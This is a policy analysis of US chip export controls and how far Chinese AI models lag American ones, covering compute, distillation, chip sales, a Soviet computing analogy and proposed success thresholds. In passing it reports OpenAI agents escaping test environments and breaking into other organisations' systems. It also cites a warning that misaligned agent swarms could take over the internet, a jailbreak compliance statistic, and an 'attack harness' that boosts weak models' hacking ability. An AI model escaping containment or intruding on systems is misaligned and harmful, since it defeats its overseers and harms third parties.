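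A Chinese EUV machine would do more than any other development to help China close the gap. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, relayed reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and hoped for volume production in 2027. AI Futures Project expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and thinks matching TSMC will take many years. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless the controls eroded or China solved several hard problems in record time.

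China could also make more chips with the older machines. Feith calls chipmaking equipment perhaps the most important part of the controls and complains that China still buys enormous amounts of it, from American firms through loopholes and from Japanese and Dutch suppliers. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press Japan and the Netherlands to adopt the American rules.

Even with enough processors, Huawei would also need high-bandwidth memory. No Chinese company yet makes it in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own memory but has not named the manufacturer. It also plans to present a memory design with twice as many data connections in a given area as the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce (TechNode, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and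 SK hynix*, 2026). Even a good design would help only once a factory could produce it in the millions.

The November 2026 rule makes the production problem harder in the short run. Chinese chip designers usually pay other companies to make their chips. A foreign factory could previously accept such an order without a licence if it confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule ended that exemption for advanced chips, including the 16-nanometre ones common in phones and cars, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报). Shares in Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, fell by a quarter in one day. Designers who lose their foreign manufacturers will look for Chinese ones, so phone and car chips may compete with AI chips for the same scarce production lines.

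In the longer run, the rule could have the opposite effect. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said it gave Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip industry. Feith answers that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls, and came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American restrictions. His point about Beijing's motives is fair, but it doesn't settle how Chinese AI companies would behave, since most preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them.

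The ratio would also fall if American growth slowed. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the American lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition to data centres. In its financial model, the United States is one of the two most attractive places to build, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth. China has less trouble with electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates it ahead of the G7 and its partners in energy, though well behind in semiconductors. If China had plenty of power and its own EUV machines, and America could not connect its data centres, China could plausibly take the lead in compute during the 2030s.

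### One national laboratory

Beijing could close much of the gap sooner by concentrating its chips. CSIS argues that China needs only one laboratory with enough compute to match the best American one, so national totals are the wrong measure. It thinks Beijing will probably try this but expects the strategy to fail in the long run, because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030 and a mix of smuggled, modified and Chinese chips could not supply them.

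Training runs have not grown as that argument requires, and the larger Chinese companies could already carry out runs the size of most of Anthropic's in 2026. Pooling compute is therefore less necessary for the final run than CSIS assumed, and would mainly help with experiments. If OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry, it would have twice as much as a Chinese laboratory with half the national total. The formula gives a lag of less than three months for that laboratory, and about five months for one with a quarter of the total.

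Those figures are optimistic for China, because the pooled chips would not work as one machine. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips run on different software, and developers complain that Huawei's is unstable and poorly documented. As of July 2025, Huawei's largest publicly known training runs had used only several thousand of its own chips. In addition, more than a third of the compute that Chinese companies used in spring 2026 was in other countries, where Beijing can't easily reassign it.

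Pooling would have other drawbacks. The companies that lost their chips would have few left for serving customers or doing research, and one of those companies might have become the next DeepSeek. Beijing has had trouble with centralisation before. In 2018 it gave its science ministry duties from 15 other bodies, but five years later it took many of those duties away because the ministry was overloaded with administrative work.

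CSIS adds that a large cluster could escape notice by drawing its power from an aluminium smelter's supply, and that American officials might learn of a major Chinese advance only one or two years later. A secret laboratory could therefore reach the frontier while every published measurement still showed a lag.

### Better methods or stolen ones

Chinese developers could do without more chips if they found a way to build AI with far fewer. The Transformer became dominant partly because it made good use of the processors available at the time, and CSIS thinks China has a strong incentive to look for a design that doesn't depend on such processors. It considers a surprise breakthrough of this kind a greater danger than steady Chinese progress in chipmaking, but does not estimate how likely one is.

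Z.ai offered a possible example on 23 November 2026. Its GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, but the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If the design saved as much training compute as it did parameters, it would shorten the lag in the formula by three and a half to five months for as long as American companies lacked it. That assumption is doubtful, because the number of parameters is only a loose guide to training cost, and Z.ai's claims about its previous models have not always held up in private tests. Even a fourfold saving would not make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. The lag in the formula would fall from 8.6 months to about three and a half, and American laboratories would try to reproduce the design as soon as they heard of it.

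Stealing a model's weights would let the follower draw level without discovering anything itself, but only until the leader used its extra compute to pull ahead again. Parrack thinks American laboratories would probably need government help to protect themselves against a foreign state.

To pass the leader, the follower would need to add something of its own to what it stole. Combining stolen weights with a compute-saving design would be dangerous, because the design would reduce the follower's compute disadvantage, which normally lets the leader pull away again. There is no published estimate of the probability that the follower would get both, but this seems much less likely than getting either one alone.

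### Renewed sales of American chips

The quickest way for China to get more compute is to buy it. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies with unrestricted access to H200-class chips could build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money, some of which Beijing would probably pay. According to AI Frontiers, enough H200s might allow Chinese developers to train models that compete with American ones.

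The number of chips China gets matters more than whether sales are permitted. The 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong could carry out a dozen training runs of 10²⁶ calculations each at the same time. But they would raise China's total compute by only about a fifth, which shortens the lag by three weeks under the formula. To draw level, China would have to buy several million chips while American companies were competing for the same supply.

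Better chips would make it easier for the follower to catch up or pass. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) examined a proposal to sell China a reduced version of Nvidia's top chip, the B300, with half the performance at half the price. A buyer could get the same computing power for the same money by ordering twice as many, so limiting the performance of each chip does little if buyers can order more.

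Sales on that scale would need both governments to change course. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the January decision on the H200 as a notable loosening, but Beijing then blocked most of the imports. American politics has since moved toward tighter controls. Democrats won Congress in November, and bills to restrict chip sales, rentals and smuggling have support in both parties. Jensen Huang has returned to Nvidia, but Nanos and colleagues do not expect his return to restore the old arrangements.

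In one of the two scenarios in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the loopholes stay open and Chinese companies catch up. China also gains ground in Rhodium's looser scenario, but even with strong chip production it has only a third of American compute in 2030.

### The November rule as a test

Chinese developers have begun to lose their largest source of compute, so the next year should show how much they needed it. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

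According to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, Moonshot planned to make its next model significantly larger than Kimi K3 and wanted more of Nvidia's current generation of chips for it. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reported that the company has now abandoned a $150 million contract to rent such chips in Indonesia. At the late-November market price of $7.19 an hour per chip, that money would have rented about 2,400 of them for a year.

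A longer interval between releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were no further behind on the day it came out. Suppose a model and its successor are each five months behind at release. If the successor arrives after six months, the lag grows from five months to 11 in the meantime and averages eight. If it arrives after a year, the lag reaches 17 months and averages 11. The lag for China as a whole would increase less, since other companies would release models in between.

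The compute formula predicts a smaller effect. Losing every chip it rents abroad would cut China's compute from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 1.8 million, which would add only 1.6 months to the lag. Moonshot may depend unusually heavily on rented chips, or its sources may be exaggerating. But if Chinese models in general fall back by much more than two months, compute matters more to a follower than the formula implies. That would mean restricting compute could lengthen the American lead by more than the formula predicts, and it would weaken the claim that a developer can keep following with very little compute.

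The effect of the new chip rule will be hard to isolate because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of the existing delay to those defences and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Data centres that already served Chinese companies also have until mid-February to get licences, so the rule's full effect may not appear before the spring.

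The most useful evidence will be when a Chinese model matches Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on Epoch's index. If the old lag holds, that should happen by about July 2027. If it happened by then despite a real loss of rented chips, it would be hard to argue that a compute shortage had kept Chinese developers behind.

### The Soviet copies of IBM's computers

The Soviet Union lagged behind the West in computing for decades during the Cold War. The United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949, and restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. Soviet engineers could design good machines, such as the BESM-6, which was completed in 1967 and did about a million operations a second. But the country had several families of computers that could not run one another's programs, and it was short of software for all of them.

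IBM had solved that problem with System/360, a family of compatible machines announced in 1964. Between 1967 and 1969 the Soviet government decided to build a family that would run IBM's programs, and brought its East European allies into the project. In a detailed 1978 history, N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman described these machines as functional copies. The engineers reproduced the System/360's instructions, but not necessarily its circuits, and gained access to a library of software that would have taken them many years to write.

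IBM delivered its first System/360 in 1965, and the Soviet bloc began producing its version, Ryad, in about 1972. IBM's next family, System/370, reached customers in 1971, and the Ryad equivalents followed from about 1977. The lag was six or seven years both times, though the exact figure depends on whether one counts prototypes or regular production.

The decision to copy helps explain why the Soviet bloc did not lead. Once its designers committed to IBM's instructions and software, they had to wait for IBM's next family of computers before they could copy it. Copying does not explain why they took so long. Amdahl, an American company backed by Japan's Fujitsu, also built machines that ran IBM's software, and in 1975 it delivered one faster than IBM's best model. A company with good components and a reason to hurry could copy IBM's design and still build a faster machine.

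Soviet factories often lacked both the technology and the incentive to improve their computers. CoCom export controls limited their access to Western components and chipmaking equipment, while the planned economy rewarded them for meeting production targets. Their customers could not go elsewhere, so the factories had little to gain from better disk drives, maintenance or software support. The controls did not prevent prompt repairs, and the persistence of such failings suggests that the planned economy caused much of the Soviet lag in computing. The controls seem to have added to it, especially in chips, but nobody can precisely separate the two effects, because the Soviet Union had both problems throughout.

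The Chinese chipmaker SMIC's trouble with advanced lithography resembles the Soviet difficulty in making modern components, and Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia's software partly resembles the Soviet dependence on IBM's. But Chinese AI companies compete fiercely for customers, who can switch to a rival within minutes. In that respect they are more like Amdahl, the American maker of IBM-compatible computers, than like a Soviet factory. They also develop methods of their own, which American developers such as Arcee have adopted. The Soviet case shows that a follower can stay behind for a very long time, but the planned economy was probably the main reason it did, and Chinese AI has no counterpart to that.

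## Is a small, stable lag a success or a failure of the controls?

Seven months is a fair single figure for the lag that evaluators measured in 2026. Supporters of the controls call it a success and critics call it a failure. They can do so without disagreeing about any test result, because they want the controls to achieve different things. The debate contains at least five aims:

- to keep China from ever reaching a dangerous capability
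- to reach a decisive capability first
- to gain time to prepare defences
- to put more AI to work in the economy and the armed forces
- to leave Chinese AI weaker than it would have been without the controls

### Keeping a capability out of China's hands

If the aim is to stop Chinese models from ever being able to help someone make a biological weapon, a seven-month lag is a failure, because it only delays the danger. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download one and remove its safeguards, which are often weak to begin with. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied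 with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

No realistic version of the chip controls could meet this standard for long. If methods improve sixfold a year, a capability that takes 216 units of compute today will take one unit in three years. To keep it out of China's reach, the United States would have to shrink China's stock of compute just as fast, but that stock is growing. Lennart Heim, who supports the controls, wrote for RAND that they impose costs but do not create absolute barriers.

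### Being first to something decisive

President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). On that view, a seven-month lead is a success if the first country to gain a capability can use it to do something the second cannot undo when it gains the same capability seven months later.

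Anthropic argues that military advantages from AI will arrive quickly. When a model gains a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate a swarm of drones, the government that controls the model can use that ability within weeks. But a follower could move just as fast once it had a similar model. If each side needed one month to put the ability into use, the leader would have it to itself for seven months. Any lasting advantage would have to come from what the leader did in that time.

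In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but asks, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" Bauschard doubts that anyone has shown how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter.

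Anthropic gives the usual reply that automated AI research would turn a small lead into a large one. It also expects advanced models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, which would extend the lead to other technologies.

A small lead might grow in this way, but the reply is less convincing about power, because a country with far better models would still need factories to build what they design. The lead also grows only if the leader's discoveries don't leak too quickly. So far the evidence is a rough doubling of pace inside one company, which is far from a decisive advantage.

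Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories and alliances unimportant. Amodei also worries about control and warned in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The United States would gain little by building such a system before its rival.

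### The head start with Claude Mythos Preview

The case for a short lag is strongest where defenders can use the time. The best test so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged so good at hacking that on 7 April 2026 it released the model only to selected organisations. They could use it to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar.

At least one of them made quick use of it. Anthropic reports that developers of the Firefox web browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025.

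How long the head start lasted depends on what one thinks ended it.

| What ended the head start | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did better on one set of hacking challenges | Late April 2026 | About two weeks |
| Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of nearly the same ability | 9 June 2026 | Nine weeks |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview in hacking, if the usual lag holds | October or November 2026 | Six to seven months |
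| A Chinese model matches its general ability, on scaling01's forecast | About March 2027 | 11 months |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 ended Mythos Preview's technical monopoly, but their developers can still refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, so the arrival of one is the more important deadline for defenders.

By the autumn, open models were close to Mythos Preview's level in cyber capability but had not clearly reached it. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well short of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. Counted back from October, when Epoch was reporting that lag, this means March or April, just before or just after Mythos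 Preview was announced.

Matching an unusually good model may also take longer than the usual lag. Ho's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A follower that stayed six to seven months behind the trend would then match Mythos Preview's exploitation ability after 13 or 14 months, in May or June 2027. The general frontier has recently moved faster than before, and if the exploitation trend has also steepened since April, the wait would be shorter.

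Attackers might not have to wait for a better model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models on finding flaws and carrying out attacks, according to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026). Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to complete a whole attack without human help. The next best models mentioned, both American, scored 49 and 46. But a Claude Sonnet model that scored only 13 alone performed about as well as Mythos when the testers connected it to an "attack harness", software that gives a model hacking tools and helps it recover from mistakes. Booz Allen expected most of the other models to reach Mythos's level within six months, or by about March 2027. Its forecast deserves less weight than its test results, because it sells cybersecurity services and benefits from alarm. If the harness result also holds for open-weight models, the head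 start was shorter than comparisons of models alone suggest.

### Were months enough?

In October 2026, about six months after the restricted release, so many critical flaws became public at once that people called the month "Black October". One was in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their code. The people who respond to such emergencies were reportedly overstretched. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described Black October as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise.

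Lambert nevertheless thought this suggested the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. Defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get published. But attackers also learn where to look once a flaw is published, and each user then has to install the repair. Lambert expected the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

Extra months might give defenders time to repair more flaws. If they repaired a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, an invented rate, 21% of the original flaws would be left after seven months, 4% after 14 months, and less than 1% after 24 months. Most of the flaws would be gone after seven months, but an attacker may need only one. Real defenders also repair flaws at very different speeds. Firefox has skilled developers and updates itself on most users' computers, whereas a hospital or a water company may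 run old software that nobody maintains.

Seven months was therefore probably enough for some of the most important software, but not nearly enough for the internet as a whole. A government judging the controls by this standard could reasonably call the lag a partial success.

The chip controls deserve only some of the credit for the head start. Anthropic created it by withholding its model, and OpenAI, which the controls do not restrict, was the first to reduce it. The controls may have made a Chinese company less likely to build such a model first, or to release an open-weight equivalent within weeks. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had been first, the Chinese government could have used the model to penetrate American infrastructure further. A Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted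 an automatic Gatling gun.

### More AI at work

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the competition into compute, models and applications, and the lag measures only models. Heim told American policymakers in 2025 not to overreact if Chinese models caught up. He thinks America's real advantage is the number of models it can run at once. He compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many of them, in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research (RAND). It can also sell AI services to the rest of the world, which gives it influence.

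Parrack takes a similar view and works out how large the American advantage would be if China concentrated on research. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China uses half a unit for research, the United States can match it with half a unit. That leaves the United States 8.5 units for running models and China half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack thinks this would be enough for several AI defenders against every AI attacker.

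By this standard the length of the lag hardly matters. The controls would succeed if China could run far fewer copies of its models than the United States, even if those models were just as good as American ones. A two-year lag would not make the controls a success if China had as many chips.

Which chips matter most also depends on the standard. Selling China the H20, which is better at running models than at training them, did little to threaten America's lead in building new models but removed much of the advantage that Heim and Parrack describe. Counting the H20s by memory speed would cut Parrack's ratio from nine to less than six.

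A country's chips also have to reach people who use them well. Anthropic considers model quality the most important part of the competition, but it warns that China could overcome a deficit in quality by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones, yet China gains power because its companies and armed forces put them to better use. Finding out whether that is happening would require measuring how much useful work AI does in each country, which the compute ratio doesn't measure.

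### A lead long enough to spend

By Anthropic's standard, a stable lag of seven months is much closer to failure than to success. Anthropic wants a much longer lead than the present one, and thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its pessimistic scenario, where the two countries are "neck-and-neck", Chinese models are only a few months behind.

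One of its reasons is safety. When a rival is close behind, companies are under pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments are reluctant to pass rules that might slow their companies down. A longer lead would let the Americans slow down without losing first place. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, Amodei suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making sure its systems were safe, but that would use up almost all of a seven-month lead.

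Whether the leader slows down or stops, the most extra time it can gain for safety research before the follower catches up is the length of its lead. Suppose the Americans are seven months ahead and go at half speed while the Chinese keep their old pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts 14 months. In that time American models make seven months' worth of normal progress, which gives safety researchers seven extra months.

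In September 2026 Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, American developers could take that time without falling behind. This assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down too. If much of their progress comes from American models and methods, they would, and American developers could delay for longer than the length of their lead.

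Parrack thinks the United States has a big enough lead to slow down. Rushing can also cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and lose no time overall. With nine times China's compute, the United States could also put twice as much compute as China into research and still have plenty left for safety and security. This argument depends on the controls preserving that ratio and on American companies protecting their secrets.

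The controls might produce a 12-month lead, the lower end of what Anthropic wants, but the upper end of 24 months is doubtful. Amodei has predicted that a package of measures against China, carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Under the earlier growth assumptions, the formula based on compute alone requires a compute ratio of 25 for a 12-month lag, but Rhodium Group's strictest scenario reaches only 17 by 2030. At that ratio, the lag would be about 14 months if Chinese methods were also half a year out of date, and 24 months only if they were two years out of date. A seven-month lead could also grow to 24 months in about three years if automation made American research run 1.9 times as fast and none of that research leaked.

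### Compared with what?

The fairest standard may be whether China is further behind than it would have been without the controls. Judging that from a seven-month lag requires an estimate of what the lag would otherwise have been. If spending alone had produced a compute ratio of about four and a half, the formula would give a lag of 5.6 months, instead of the 8.6 it gives for the present ratio of ten. The controls would then have added three months, but that estimate depends on the guess about spending.

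Even critics who accept such a gain can argue that its drawbacks outweigh it. Nvidia's main argument is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* notes that Anthropic's support for stronger controls puts it at odds with both Nvidia and Microsoft. Critics also argue that Washington can threaten to cut off Chinese developers as long as they build on American chips and software, but loses that leverage if they switch to Huawei. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the competition as one with no winners and many losers.

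Anthropic replies, as Feith does, that Beijing was pursuing self-reliance well before the controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's move to its own chips. If that executive is right, selling chips would not give the United States much lasting influence. Beijing's refusal to allow large-scale imports of the H200 suggests the same.

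### What the controls cost

Lost sales are the easiest cost to see. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were almost $10 billion a year before it stopped shipping, and Chinese companies had earlier bought almost $18 billion of H20s. But as long as American companies can't get all the chips they want, Nvidia can sell most of what it makes elsewhere, so its loss for now is smaller than these figures. The loss will matter more once supply catches up with demand and Huawei has had several years without its largest foreign competitor in the Chinese market. Beijing's own restrictions would account for part of that loss.

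Retaliation could do more harm. Paul Triolo blames the controls for provoking China into restricting exports of rare earths, which many industries need. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the semiconductor supply chain. It threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule also affects countries outside the dispute, because companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences for advanced chips.

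The controls may also make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on safety. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's help while openly trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, which do threaten its business.

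Anthropic believes talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. A weaker party may have more reason to negotiate, but it may also suspect that any agreement to slow down is a way of keeping it behind. Chinese officials have voiced that suspicion. On 9 September the commerce ministry, answering American complaints about distillation, accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". It also said in the statement that China was willing to hold constructive discussions on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presented a version of the remark about hegemony as the ministry's answer to Amodei's first essay, but the ministry appears to have made it three days before the essay came out. The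 foreign ministry did answer the essay, saying "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI.

The chip controls have not ruled out cooperation so far. While they were in force, the two presidents agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, and in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The commerce ministry says the November rule departs from what the presidents agreed. If the talks stall or the hotline goes unused, the rule will be one plausible reason.

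Whether the benefits are worth these costs depends on the aim. If it is to keep a capability out of China permanently, the controls cost a great deal and can't achieve it. They do provide a large, measurable advantage in the number of AI workers, and the lost sales are small compared with what the leading American companies spend on data centres. Three extra months of lead are worth little if AI's effects are gradual, but might justify almost any commercial cost if automated research makes a small lead decisive.

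### Thresholds set in advance

Leadership denial can turn into a claim that no evidence could contradict. A defender can say that the controls have stopped China from leading if it is seven months behind, that they have worked even better if it falls two years behind, and that smuggling or weak enforcement is to blame if it draws level. Anthropic comes close to this when it calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the narrow gap partly to loopholes and distillation. That explanation may be correct, but it can be tested only if Anthropic accepts that closing the loopholes should lengthen the lag. Critics can make their own claim just as hard to test by treating a short lag as proof that the controls don't work and a long one as proof that they will provoke China into catching up.

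Both sides could avoid this by agreeing in advance which results would count as success or failure. The table lists suggested thresholds for the end of 2027, and any result between them would count as inconclusive.

| Aim | What to measure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a capability out of China | Chinese models' results on a private test of help with biological weapons | No model passes | Any model passes |
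| Be first to a decisive capability | When each side can automate AI research fully | The US is first and its lead then grows for six months | China is first, or follows within three months |
| Gain time for defence | Share of serious flaws repaired before an open-weight model can exploit them | Over 90% | Under 50% |
| Put more AI to work | Compute ratio by user, counted by memory speed | Above 5 | Below 3 |
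| Do better than without controls | Change in China's average lag after it loses rented chips | Grows by two months or more | Stays the same or shrinks |

The numbers are judgement calls, and someone with better data might choose others. Nobody publishes a count of repaired flaws that would settle the question about defence. If neither side has fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, there will also be no result to judge. The comparison with a world without controls is imperfect because the crackdown on distillation coincided with the chip rule.

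Critics of the controls also need thresholds. If the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance enough to defeat their purpose, Huawei's output should start to gain on Nvidia's. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A figure of 8% or more in 2027 would be good evidence for the critics. A figure near 2% would suggest that the controls have not yet done much to boost Chinese chip production, even if they have made China more ambitious.
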